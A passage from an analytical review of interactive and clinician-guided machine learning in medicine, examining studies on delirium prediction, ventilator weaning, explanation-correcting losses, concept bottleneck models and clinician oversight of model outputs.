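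Physicians told the developers which facts about a patient mattered most, such as age, abnormal sodium and orders for sedatives. After an automatic method screened the features, the physicians kept those that made medical sense. They also compared candidate models on a dashboard and gave feedback for the next round. For comparison, the developers built an automatic version from the same admissions, selecting its features using only the data. In Holzinger's scheme, choosing features before training is ordinary supervised learning, so only the repeated rounds of feedback bring this study close to interactive machine learning.

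The researchers trained both versions on admissions between April 2010 and September 2014 and tested them on the following six months. F1 was 0.719 with physician guidance and 0.652 without. The patient counts below were reconstructed from the published rates and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Delirium cases found, of 133 | False alarms, of 376 | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With physician guidance | 97 | 40 | 0.719 | 0.902 |
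| Automatic | 87 | 47 | 0.652 | 0.882 |

The published recall was 0.729 with guidance and 0.654 without it. These figures match 97 and 87 of 133 delirium cases, so guidance helped the model find about ten more patients with delirium and raise seven fewer false alarms. But Qin and colleagues report a test set of 104 admissions, and no number of delirium cases up to 104 produces both recall figures. Subtracting the 3,353 admissions they say they used for training from the 3,862 leaves 509, which is exactly the reconstructed total.

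The figures in a second table in the paper do fit a total of 104 admissions, 38 of them with delirium, but that table gives the guided model an F1 of only 0.646 for what is supposedly the same test. The two tables apparently describe different sets of patients. In the smaller set, 37% had delirium, although the paper reports 23% to 28% for each six-month period.

The ten extra patients could also be luck, depending on how many of the same cases the two models found. If the guided model found every case that the automatic one found plus ten more, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But chance could easily explain the difference if the guided model found 30 cases that the automatic one missed and missed 20 that the automatic one found. The paper doesn't report how many cases both models found.

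The choice of test period matters more. The researchers also held out each of the ten six-month periods in turn, and the automatic version did better on average, with an F1 of 0.749 against 0.701 for the guided version. The guided version's scores ranged from 0.646 to 0.719, so the headline comparison comes from its best period. The automatic version scored 0.652 in that period, well below its own average. The researchers also claim that the guided version had the higher F1 in every period, but this can't be true if the automatic version's average exceeds the guided version's best score.

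The guided model's scores varied much less across the periods, with a standard deviation of 0.024 compared with 0.136 for the other model. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model that scores about 0.70 every time to one that averages 0.75 but sometimes does far worse. The study is therefore better evidence that physicians made the model more consistent than that they made it more accurate.

The model may also be detecting delirium that doctors have already recognized. One of its leading features is F05, the diagnosis code for delirium, recorded in the emergency room. If a doctor there has already diagnosed delirium, an alert adds little. Another leading feature is the number of orders for antipsychotics, which doctors may prescribe because a patient is already delirious. Qin and colleagues accept that their model is better suited to detecting delirium in hospital records than to early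 warning. They add that the diagnosis codes are independent of the labels, which came from a review of patients' charts. Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotics as a predictor, had a similar problem, and physicians' involvement did not remove it from Qin's model.

The researchers also tested the guided model on 358 admissions to one of the hospitals between 2018 and 2020. Its F1 was 0.693, close to its earlier average, which suggests that several years of dataset shift did little to reduce its performance. They report no result for the automatic version on these patients, so the test can't show whether the physicians' guidance was the reason.

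### Clinicians reviewing a model's rules

If clinicians mainly help by removing coincidences, the benefit should appear at a new hospital, where those coincidences no longer hold. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model that predicts whether a child on a ventilator will be successfully off it 12 hours later. Removing the breathing tube too early can mean putting it back, and leaving it in too long exposes the child to lung injury and infection.

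The algorithm first produced 46 rules, each of which describes a group of patients, such as children on low ventilator pressure who are deeply sedated. Twenty-five clinicians from two intensive care units then rated whether each group had a better or worse chance than the average patient. They didn't see the model's own estimate. The researchers ranked the rules once by the model's estimates and once by the clinicians' ratings, and calculated the disagreement for each rule:

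$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{\text{model's rank} - \text{clinicians' rank}}{\text{standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings}}$$

The model ranked one rule 22nd and the clinicians ranked it 13th, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Dividing the nine-place gap by the standard deviation gives a disagreement of about 31. For another rule, the ranks were 7th and 26th and the standard deviation was 0.59, which gives about −32. The two disagreements are similar in size, although the second gap is 19 places, because the clinicians agreed more closely with one another on the first rule. The researchers then weakened or deleted the rules with the largest disagreements and refitted the model.

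Deleting the three most disputed rules worked best. At the hospital that had supplied the training data, AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814, a difference consistent with chance. At the other hospital, it rose from 0.791 to 0.799 (95% confidence interval for the improvement, 0.002 to 0.013). Digitale and colleagues consider this improvement unlikely to matter clinically. They suggest that the two hospitals' patients may have been too similar for a larger effect.

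Accuracy held up better at the new hospital, as the theory predicts, but only when the researchers acted on just a few strong disagreements. When they deleted ten rules, the model became significantly worse at the first hospital and was no longer clearly better at the second. They had no spare data for choosing how many rules to delete, so three is the number that worked best on the test patients, out of several tried, and may not be best elsewhere.

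Each clinician answered the survey once, in about 20 minutes, without seeing how the answers changed the model. By Holzinger's test, this isn't interactive learning. Still, it shows that a modest amount of advice from real clinicians can be useful, and an interactive method would have to do better than this survey to justify the extra time.

A clinician's correction may also trade one kind of error for another. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes rules an algorithm learned for using outpatients' reported symptoms to spot those in trouble. Medical experts suggested several changes, but the researchers could test only one, which added a condition to a rule. Precision rose and recall fell. Recall could not have risen, because an extra condition can't make a rule flag additional patients. Whether the new rule is better depends on how the hospital weighs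 false alarms against missed emergencies, which a single accuracy figure doesn't reflect.

### Clinicians editing the training data

Clinicians can also teach a model by repairing the data it learns from. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 doctors, nurses and other health workers ten minutes to improve a model that detects diabetes. One randomly assigned group of 37 edited the training data by hand, choosing which features to include and which range of values to allow. The other 37 reviewed corrections proposed by software and chose which to apply. Both groups could retrain the model as often as they liked.

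In the manual group, 84% of participants ended with a more accurate model than they started with, compared with 67% in the other group. This is good evidence that health workers do better with direct control than with a list of proposed corrections. It doesn't show that they do better than software alone, because the study had no group in which software applied the corrections without an expert. On average, 29% of attempts in the manual group brought no improvement, and some made the model worse.

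Pursuing this goal can make a model look better than it is. For example, a nurse might exclude everyone with an unusually high blood-sugar reading because such readings look like errors. If the software also leaves those patients out of the test, accuracy may rise only because the remaining cases are easier. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't report whether they measured accuracy on patients whom the participants' edits could not affect. They acknowledge that direct control may introduce bias or overfitting, and they recommend that several experts review each change.

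### Corrections to a language model's answers

Teaching may work differently for language models, where a correction can become a written rule. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested a system called FD-SCoPE in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026). The system answers questions about a table of 159 records of cancer drug trials. Some questions concern facts that the table doesn't contain, such as the type of molecule a drug targets. For these, the system selects the relevant trials with a database query and works out the missing fact, often with a short program.

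When an expert corrects some of the answers, the language model writes a program that reproduces the corrected values. If there are enough corrected values, the system holds some out and stores the program only if it also gets at least 90% of those right. The language model's parameters never change. The system learns by collecting programs and approved queries, which an expert can read.

The researchers used 299 questions for feedback and 1,201 others for testing. After the feedback, F1 on the test questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. To check that the system hadn't just memorised answers, they repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, the share of correct values rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. Most of the gain came from a few kinds of question. F1 on dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%, while F1 on 20 of the 31 kinds changed by less than one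 point.

The system applied a rule it had learned for a related topic to 17 questions about drugs that block blood vessel growth, and F1 on those questions fell from 100% to 5.9%. Because they were only 17 of the 1,201 questions, the drop lowered the overall average by just 1.3 points. A hospital that looked only at the average would have seen a clear improvement. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert has to approve each learned rule before the system uses it.

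In this experiment, the researchers used reference answers in place of a clinician's corrections, so the simulated teacher never made a mistake, grew tired or skipped a question. They acknowledge that the results don't show how much effort the corrections would take. The experiment also doesn't test whether interaction helps, because the researchers in effect gave the system a file of 299 correct answers, as in ordinary supervised learning. It shows that a system can turn good corrections into rules that apply to new cases, but not that clinicians would supply such corrections.

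### When the teacher is wrong

Real teachers make mistakes, and the model can learn them. Suppose a model proposes labels and a clinician reviews them before the model trains on them. The model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The clinician corrects a share *c* of the wrong labels, but also changes a share *s* of the right ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

$$e \cdot c > (1-e) \cdot s, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad e > \frac{s}{c+s}$$

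A clinician who greatly improves a weak model can make a strong one worse with the same level of skill. Suppose she corrects 80% of a model's wrong labels but makes 5% of its right ones wrong. If the model is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, she fixes 160 errors and adds 40, which leaves 80. If a better model is wrong in only 40 cases, she fixes 32 and adds 48, which leaves 56. She makes the model worse whenever its error rate is below about 6%. This fits Holzinger's view that teaching helps most where data are scarce, because models trained on few cases tend to be weak. London's worry about overconfident professionals also fits, because overconfidence raises *s*, the share of right labels that the clinician makes wrong.

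In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) measured how teachers' mistakes affect models, using a task anyone can do. Eighteen people taught models to distinguish cats from dogs. They saw one, three, six or nine pictures at a time and had four seconds for each set, regardless of its size. The researchers also trained models with a simulated teacher that was always right. With one or three pictures at a time, the models taught by people did about as well as those taught by the simulated teacher. With nine, people labelled less accurately and their models did clearly worse than the simulated teacher's.

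Part of the problem came from the program's design. Once a model had learned a little, it preselected an answer for each picture, and the program recorded that answer as confirmed unless the person changed it. A radiologist in a hurry could likewise teach a model its own mistakes by leaving a bad outline uncorrected.

Active learning made the task easier by showing people only the pictures the model was unsure about, an average of 62% of the total. This helped when there were many pictures at once. But the model was wrong on about 15% of the pictures it did not show, and nobody could correct those. The experiment also gives reason to doubt studies that simulate the expert, since a perfect simulated teacher will do better than a busy person can.

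In medicine there is often no agreed answer to teach. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) write in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* that even highly experienced clinicians label the same cases inconsistently, because of bias, differences in judgement and slips. The physicians in *ClinAlign*, for example, often disagreed about which answer was better. Consulting several clinicians can average out their individual slips, but it doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

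In the ventilator study, the rule with the largest gap between clinicians' ratings and the training data described children who had been on a ventilator for about 12 hours. Clinicians rated this group among the most likely to come off it successfully, but none of the group in the training data had done so. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians pictured a child who was ready to have the tube removed after 12 hours, when the rule only meant that the child was still on the ventilator at that point. Most children needed several days. The study's method gives the most weight to rules on which clinicians agree, so it also gives the most weight to misunderstandings they share. The clinicians may have been partly right, though, because 20% of such cases in the first hospital's test data and 40% at the second hospital ended in success.

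A model can overfit to its teacher's beliefs much as it can overfit to coincidences in data. For example, a specialist who believes that delirium hardly ever occurs in patients under 50 might mark the model's alerts for younger patients as false alarms until the model stops raising them. If she also labels the test cases, the model's measured accuracy will rise even though it now misses every younger patient with delirium. The test therefore needs labels that don't come from the teacher, though even independent labels can be wrong. The method used to label cases in the Toronto study misses about a quarter of true delirium cases, so a model could correctly detect delirium in some patients and still be marked wrong.

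### Protein folding and the advance of automatic methods

Even if human guidance helps today, a better automatic method may later make it unnecessary. This has already happened with protein folding, one of Holzinger's examples. Holzinger noted that matching a protein to the best of the known structures is NP-hard, but AlphaFold works without guidance from human players like those of Foldit.

NP-hardness was a poor guide to where people would be needed, because it concerns methods that must work for every possible input, including the hardest. An automatic method can still do well on natural proteins by learning from regularities in the many structures scientists have already determined. The same caution applies to the travelling salesman problem, which is also NP-hard.

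Protein folding doesn't refute Holzinger's argument about rare diseases, since a hospital with 50 cases of CADASIL has no comparable data to learn from. But it does suggest that the case for interactive learning should rest more on missing data or context than on a problem's theoretical difficulty. It also means that a gain over the automatic methods of 2019 or 2026 may disappear when someone builds a better method or collects more data.

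### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A recent proposal about a related question offers a useful starting point. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses whether labels from an AI judge can replace labels from clinicians. It recommends comparing two models that share the same base model, cases, number of labels, training methods, computing power and evaluation conditions, so that only the source of the labels differs. A test of interactive learning needs the same discipline, but it also has to account for clinicians' time. An hour of a radiologist's work can improve a model even if she spends it labelling scans in the ordinary way. Three versions of the model would separate the effects:

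1. An automatic version learns from the existing data only.
2. A second version also receives labels from clinicians who spend a fixed number of hours on randomly chosen cases before training.
3. An interactive version learns from clinicians who spend the same number of hours correcting it as it trains.

If the second version beats the first, clinicians' knowledge helps. Interaction itself helps only if the third also beats the second. The delirium study compared something like the first and third, so any improvement could have come from the physicians' knowledge alone. Talking to them before training might have been enough, as it was for the COVID-19 researchers in Modena.

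The comparison would also need many teachers. If an excellent radiologist teaches the interactive model and an average one labels scans for the other, the result may only reflect the difference between the radiologists. Researchers could randomly assign 15 radiologists to each method, have each radiologist produce a separate model, and compare the two groups of models. They could then also measure how much the outcome depends on the teacher. Clinicians' time makes this expensive. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on prostate cancer models that used only six clinicians for this reason.

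The developers in that work constrained a model to agree with clinical experience and found that it performed about as well overall as the unconstrained version but behaved differently. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, which could matter for particular patients. Accuracy can even fall after a good correction, such as removing the asthma pattern from the pneumonia model. A fair test would therefore include patients from hospitals with different staff and equipment, report results for small groups, and use outcomes that the teachers did not label.

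The test of IMVS, the system that outlines tumours and organs, meets some of these conditions because the researchers compared the system with and without learning from real residents' corrections. The large drop in corrections per scan is stronger evidence for a learning loop than the results of the ant experiment or the delirium study. But the researchers didn't test a version trained on scans that residents had spent the same amount of time outlining in advance, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the interaction.

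## Does correcting a model's explanations make it less opaque?

A clinician can make a model more accurate without learning how it works. Teso and Kersting (2018) point out in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* that a person who labels cases for an ordinary active-learning algorithm sees neither the model's reasons nor the effect of the labels, so the model remains mostly a black box. The paper proposes explanatory interactive learning, in which the software shows an explanation with each prediction and the expert can correct both.

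### Marking a wrong reason

For a model that reads chest X-rays, one round could go like this:

1. The algorithm selects an X-ray, and the model predicts pneumonia.
2. An explanation method highlights the parts of the image that contributed most, say a patch of lung and the metal marker in the corner.
3. The radiologist agrees that the patient has pneumonia but marks the metal marker as irrelevant.
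4. The algorithm makes several copies of the X-ray in which the marker looks different and the label stays the same. It adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

The copies weaken the link between the marker and the diagnosis. An ordinary label could not do this, because the model's diagnosis was already correct. Teso and Kersting call this case "right for the wrong reasons". If the diagnosis is wrong, their method requires only the correct label.

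Teso and Kersting generate explanations with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which repeatedly changes parts of an input, records how the model's output changes and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Early in training, these explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the expert's attention to irrelevant details, so Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds.

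Like active learning, the method also tends to miss errors the model makes confidently, so the radiologist may rarely see the X-rays on which the marker most influences the model's prediction.

### A loss that penalises wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do without the altered copies and put the expert's correction directly into the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

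$$L = \underbrace{R}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 G}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2 W}_{\text{small weights}}$$

The three parts are

$$R = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\ln \hat y_{nk}, \qquad G = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial \ln \hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2, \qquad W = \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The "right answers" term compares the model's outputs with the labels. For patient *n*, *y<sub>nk</sub>* is 1 if *k* is the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the probability the model gives *k*. The term is small when the model gives the correct diagnoses high probabilities.

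In the "right reasons" term, *A<sub>nd</sub>* is 1 if the expert has marked feature *d* as irrelevant for patient *n*, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or gradient, measures how much the model's log probabilities change when that feature changes slightly. The term therefore grows when the output is sensitive to features the expert has marked as irrelevant, and *λ*<sub>1</sub> controls how much the term counts. The standard "small weights" term discourages large parameters *θ<sub>i</sub>*.

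Suppose a model has only two features, a lesion and a hospital's marker, each worth 1 if present and −1 if absent. It multiplies them by the weights *w<sub>L</sub>* and *w<sub>M</sub>*, adds the results to get *s*, and gives the patient a probability of cancer of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). In the training data, every patient with cancer has both the lesion and the marker, and every other patient has neither. An expert has marked the hospital marker as irrelevant. Two possible models produce these losses for a patient with cancer, with *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 0.01 and *λ*<sub>2</sub> = 0.0001:

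| | Relies mostly on the marker (*w<sub>L</sub>* = 1, *w<sub>M</sub>* = 2) | Relies on the lesion (*w<sub>L</sub>* = 3, *w<sub>M</sub>* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cancer, *p* | 0.9526 | 0.9526 |
| Right answers: −ln *p* | 0.0486 | 0.0486 |
| Right reasons: 0.01 × [*w<sub>M</sub>*(1 − 2*p*)]² | 0.0328 | 0 |
| Small weights: 0.0001 × (*w<sub>L</sub>*² + *w<sub>M</sub>*²) | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
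| Total loss | 0.0819 | 0.0495 |

Without the "right reasons" term, the model that relies on the marker would have a slightly lower loss (0.0491 compared with 0.0495), so training would favor it. With the term, the lesion model has a clearly lower loss. At a hospital that doesn't use the marker, the marker model gives a patient with a lesion a 27% probability of cancer, while the lesion model still gives 95%.

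Developers usually choose settings like *λ*<sub>1</sub> by checking accuracy on spare data, but that doesn't work if the spare data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*<sub>1</sub> until the first two terms are of similar size. If *λ*<sub>1</sub> is far too high, the model ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

### Experiments with digits and diseased leaves

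Ross and colleagues tested the loss on pictures of handwritten digits. They added a grey square whose shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on ordinary digits. Penalising sensitivity to the square restored the lost accuracy. In another test, which used small artificial pictures, marking 50 pictures (0.2% of the total) was enough to change which rule the network used, as long as the algorithm included the marked pictures in every training step. If this holds for scans, an expert would not have to mark every image.

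Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used both altered copies and a version of this loss in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. On clothing pictures with a similar misleading clue, one altered copy per training picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%. In this test, a program played the expert and marked every wrong reason correctly, whereas a tired radiologist would make mistakes.

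Their main test used a real scientific problem, distinguishing healthy from diseased sugar beet leaves. A network did this with 99% accuracy, which made the researchers suspicious because the task is difficult. Its heat maps showed that it was using the gel under the leaves. The researchers penalised the network for using the gel, and accuracy fell to 95%. They then removed the clue from the test images by replacing the background with average values from whole training images. The original network scored 50%, the same as guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average of the background areas instead, the scores were 81% and 87%.

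The corrected network does better under both replacements, although how much better depends heavily on how the background changes. A developer relying on the ordinary test would have rejected the correction, because using the shortcut raises the score on that test. The method also only partly worked on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, where the researchers could not fully stop the network from using the background.

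### Doctors correcting heat maps

*MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to medical images. The system trains a network and displays heat maps of the areas that contributed to each finding. If a map highlights the wrong area, a physician draws a polygon around the right one. The system then retrains the network to reduce both diagnostic errors and the difference between the heat map and the polygon.

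In one experiment, physicians outlined the relevant areas in 100 chest X-rays chosen for a rare finding, thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The researchers retrained the same network on these images with and without the outlines.

| Version of the network | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.613 | 0.129 | 0.306 |
| Retrained on labels only | 0.613 | 0.140 | 0.320 |
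| Retrained on labels and outlines | 0.675 | 0.160 | 0.375 |

This comparison is better than most in studies of clinicians' teaching because both retrained versions used the same 100 images. The outlines helped, although drawing them takes longer than labelling. The resulting model still detects the finding poorly, with about five out of six of its alarms being false. The finding is also rare, so the test set of about 1,100 images can't have contained many cases of it. The AUC reached only 0.631 when the 100 images were chosen at random.

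The researchers also recruited six ear, nose and throat specialists and paired each with an engineer. The specialists corrected heat maps on pictures taken inside the ear, concentrating on a rare label that included foreign objects such as hairs. They went through three to five rounds of retraining and spent 6 to 19 minutes on the corrections. On a scale from 1 to 7, the physicians rated the system 5.67 on average for reducing the problem of rare labels, and the engineers rated it 4.83. Several physicians noticed the heat maps moving towards the right places. Two engineers pointed out that the accuracy figures had hardly changed, which they attributed to the small number of corrections.

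Both observations can be true, because training had pushed the heat maps to match the physicians' outlines. The maps could be expected to look better even if the diagnoses stayed the same. One physician said that his ideas were now directly and accurately represented in the model, but he could not have known that from the maps alone. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the visual feedback doesn't fully ensure that physicians understand or control the model.

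### Correcting a finding instead of a picture

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, but the doctor has to guess what the network detected there. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, address this by splitting the prediction into two steps. A network first predicts findings that doctors have names for, and a simpler model then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone.

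For example, a network might look at a breast mass and predict the probability that it has a spiculated margin, meaning spikes radiating from its edge, and the probability that it distorts the surrounding tissue. The second step calculates

$$s = -2 + 3 \times \text{spiculation} + 2 \times \text{distortion}$$

and converts *s* into a probability of cancer with the same formula as before. If the network gives 0.2 for spiculation and 0.1 for distortion, *s* is −1.2 and the probability of cancer is 23%. The radiologist looks at the scan, sees clear spikes and changes the first finding to 1. Now *s* is 1.2 and the probability is 77%, so she orders a biopsy.

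The clinician can check each finding against the image and follow the rest of the calculation by hand. She can't see how the network judged the margin, but she doesn't need to, because she can look at the margin herself. Her correction affects only the decision loop unless the hospital saves it and uses it to retrain the network.

Correcting a model's findings only works if each finding represents what its name describes. When developers train the step that predicts findings together with the step that calculates cancer risk from them, the findings can also encode other information. Suppose two masses have no spikes, one scanned at a general hospital and the other at a cancer centre, where more patients have cancer. The network gives spiculation a probability of 0.01 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both values correctly indicate "no spikes", so the radiologist has nothing to correct.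 But if the second step calculates the log-odds of cancer as *s* = −2.5 + 50 × spiculation, the first patient gets a 12% probability of cancer and the second gets 88%, because the spiculation value also encodes which hospital did the scan.

A careful reader might notice the weight of 50 and suspect a problem. In a model with dozens of findings, the hidden information could be spread over many of them and be much harder to spot. Developers can keep information from passing this way by rounding each finding to yes or no before the second step, but rounding also discards uncertainty, because a margin with a probability of 0.45 then counts the same as one with 0.05.

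A list of findings may also leave out something that matters for the diagnosis. Developers can make up for this by letting the second step use the image data as well as the findings, but then the diagnosis can bypass the findings, so correcting them may have little effect.

### Feedback without retraining

In *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task*, Shimaya (2026) tested corrections on networks that detect cancer in mammograms and predict findings. In one design, the diagnosis depended on both the findings and the image data. Correcting wrong findings made almost no difference when they concerned the mass's shape, its margin or tissue distortion. Shimaya suggests that the image data, which stayed the same, dominated the diagnosis.

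Shimaya's own method also changes the image data. When a radiologist corrects a finding, the algorithm adjusts the network's internal description of the image to bring the predicted finding closer to the corrected one, then recalculates the diagnosis. The network's parameters don't change, so the method needs no retraining and the next patient's image goes to the original model. Shimaya presents this as an advantage because he says products in clinical use aren't allowed to learn from their users' feedback.

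He measured performance by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is at most 100. The test set had 361 mammograms.

| Finding corrected | No feedback | Correct feedback | Random feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 59.2 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Margin | 63.2 | 64.7 | 63.2 |
| Distortion | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Overall assessment | 62.4 | 69.8 | 62.2 |
| Margin, distortion and assessment | 64.6 | 73.4 | 64.6 |

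With all three kinds of feedback, the share of cancers found rose from 79% to 91% at a threshold that allowed one false alarm for every two images. Most of the gain came from the overall assessment, a radiologist's rating of how suspicious the mass looks. A model that becomes more accurate after being given that rating has learned little from the mass's findings. Corrections to shape, margin and distortion, which would test a doctor's understanding of the model's reasons, helped by at most 1.5 points.

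In the experiment, Shimaya took the corrections from the dataset's labels, not from radiologists, so they were right by definition, but some still made the diagnosis worse. If the feedback named a finding typical of cancer, the method could raise the cancer score of a harmless mass that had it. Shimaya warns that the method may rely too much on the person's feedback. Wrong feedback could do more damage. On lung CT scans, random feedback about spiculation lowered average precision from 58.1 to 52.6, whereas correct feedback raised it to only 59.6.

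A radiologist who consults such a system for a second opinion may also get her own opinion back. If she wrongly thinks a margin is spiculated and enters this as a correction, the cancer score will probably go up and seem to confirm her view.

### Whether the displayed explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes. All of these methods depend on faithful explanations, because an expert can correct only the reasons she sees. If the explanation leaves out a shortcut the model uses, she will approve a faulty model.

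Ross and colleagues tested explanations on data where they knew the right answer. They joined measurements of breast tumours to measurements of iris flowers, so that the flowers also predicted the label. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network must have been using them. An explanation based on gradients revealed this. LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data, so a doctor who saw its explanation would have found nothing to object to.

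Gradients can also mislead because they describe only small changes. Suppose a network treats the metal marker as present if its brightness is above 50%. When the marker is at full brightness, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient and the "right reasons" penalty are both zero, even though removing the marker could reverse the diagnosis. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients may be zero when a model is far from changing its answer, as it would be if a shortcut made it confident.

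A penalty that moves a heat map onto a lesion doesn't necessarily stop the network from using a marker elsewhere in the picture. Shi and colleagues, like Schramowski and colleagues, calculate heat maps from one of the network's last layers, where each point summarises a large area of the picture, so the point above the lesion may also contain information about the marker.

Some shortcuts aren't confined to a region that a clinician could mark. In the study by Zech and colleagues, most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital. A radiologist could tell the algorithm to ignore the metal marker and everything else outside the lungs, but it might still be able to identify the hospital from the lungs.

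A better check is to change the suspected shortcut and see whether the output changes, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the background of the leaves and DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays. This doesn't rely on the explanation being faithful, but somebody still has to suspect the right shortcut. If nobody does, a test at another hospital may still show that something is wrong.

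### From a black box to a glass box

*A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (2017) defines iML as integrating a person into the algorithm's loop and equates this with turning a black box into a glass box. Its example is another ant colony searching for a short round trip. The user can pause the search, click on a point and decide, for instance, that half of the ants reaching it should go next to point B and a tenth to point E. The remaining ants follow the usual rules.

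The user gains control over the search this way, but not necessarily understanding, just as a doctor can adjust a dose of lithium without knowing how the drug works. The ant algorithm also wasn't opaque in the way a neural network is, because its rules fit on a page and a programmer can read them whether or not anyone intervenes. The experiment didn't test whether users understood the algorithm better afterwards, so it offers no evidence that interaction would make a medical network more transparent.

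If a radiologist teaches a deep network to ignore the metal marker, she knows one thing it should no longer use, but she doesn't know what it uses instead. Over months of teaching she may learn its habits, such as a tendency to mistake old scars for tumours. This knowledge is useful, but a colleague on the night shift who never taught the model doesn't have it. The colleague sees the same score and the same kind of heat map as she would have without any teaching. A log of corrections could show her which faults the teachers had found, but not whether the retraining had removed them.

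Named findings would probably help that colleague more. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, and 44 said they use important imaging features to explain a diagnosis to colleagues. An example of such an explanation is "the margin is spiculated." A red patch on a heat map provides this kind of explanation only if the colleague can tell what the network found there.

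Researchers could test the glass-box claim by asking doctors who had not taught a model to predict its outputs on new cases, some of which contain a known shortcut. If the doctors predicted a corrected model's outputs more accurately than an uncorrected model's, the corrections would have made the model less opaque to them. Nobody ran this test on MEDebiaser. The only participants in that study who made no corrections were the engineers, who rated the system but did not predict its outputs.

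Supporters can reply that doctors only need to find and remove the model's harmful reasons, not understand the whole network. The leaf experiment shows that this is at least partly possible. Rudin called on people to stop explaining black boxes, and Schramowski and colleagues respond by urging them to start interacting with the explanations. An explanation that reveals one shortcut but misses another is still useful if the expert can fix the one it reveals.

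Ross and colleagues also partly address cases where the expert doesn't know what to mark. Their algorithm can train a series of models, penalising each new one for using the features that earlier models relied on most. The models may be about equally accurate for different reasons, and the expert chooses the one whose reasons make the most sense. On the tumour and flower data, the later models relied less on the flowers, although nobody had marked them as irrelevant. The approach should work best if accurate models are as varied as Rudin suspects.

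This reply is a good argument for correcting explanations, provided that someone judges the correction by testing the model's behaviour rather than by looking at the new heat map. But it supports a weaker claim than that the model becomes a glass box, because a network's behaviour can improve while the network remains just as hard to read. Concept bottleneck models do make part of the computation readable, but their structure is what makes this possible. A colleague could follow the step from findings to diagnosis just as well if no clinician had ever corrected the model.

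## Does a clinician in the decision loop catch the model's errors?

If opaque models should not make medical decisions alone, a hospital can have a clinician review their outputs. Legal duties of oversight also rely on this kind of review. It makes care safer only if the clinician notices the model's errors and seldom overrules its correct outputs.

Most trials compare clinicians who see a model's advice with clinicians who don't, which shows whether the model helps clinicians. To find out whether clinicians make the model safer, researchers also have to measure how well the model does by itself. Suppose physicians diagnose 75% of cases correctly without a model and 85% with it, while the model alone gets 90% right. The model has improved the physicians' results, but letting the model decide alone would have led to fewer errors.

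These trials test advice from finished models, which the participating clinicians did not teach. They therefore provide evidence about the decision loop but no direct evidence about the learning loop.

### Four ways to divide the work

If a radiologist sees the AI's score before she has formed an opinion about the scan, she may anchor on the score, staying close to it even if the scan suggests something else.

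The clinician can also make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. She can then compare the two, but she may hold on to a wrong diagnosis that the model could have corrected.

In breast screening, AI sometimes works as an additional reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their first readings. If the AI's risk score passed a threshold, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the usual two readers, although the meeting could still dismiss a correct AI alarm.

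Finally, the model can decide some cases itself and hand over the rest to a clinician. This saves the most time, but nobody reviews the cases the model decides.

### Learning to defer

A simple way to choose which cases to hand over is to pick those with the highest entropy. But a clinician may do no better on these cases than the model. In learning to defer, an algorithm trains the model and the handover rule together, taking the clinician's accuracy into account. It tries to reduce this loss:

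$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-r_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq y_i] + r_i\big(\mathbf{1}[m_i \neq y_i] + c\big)\Big]$$

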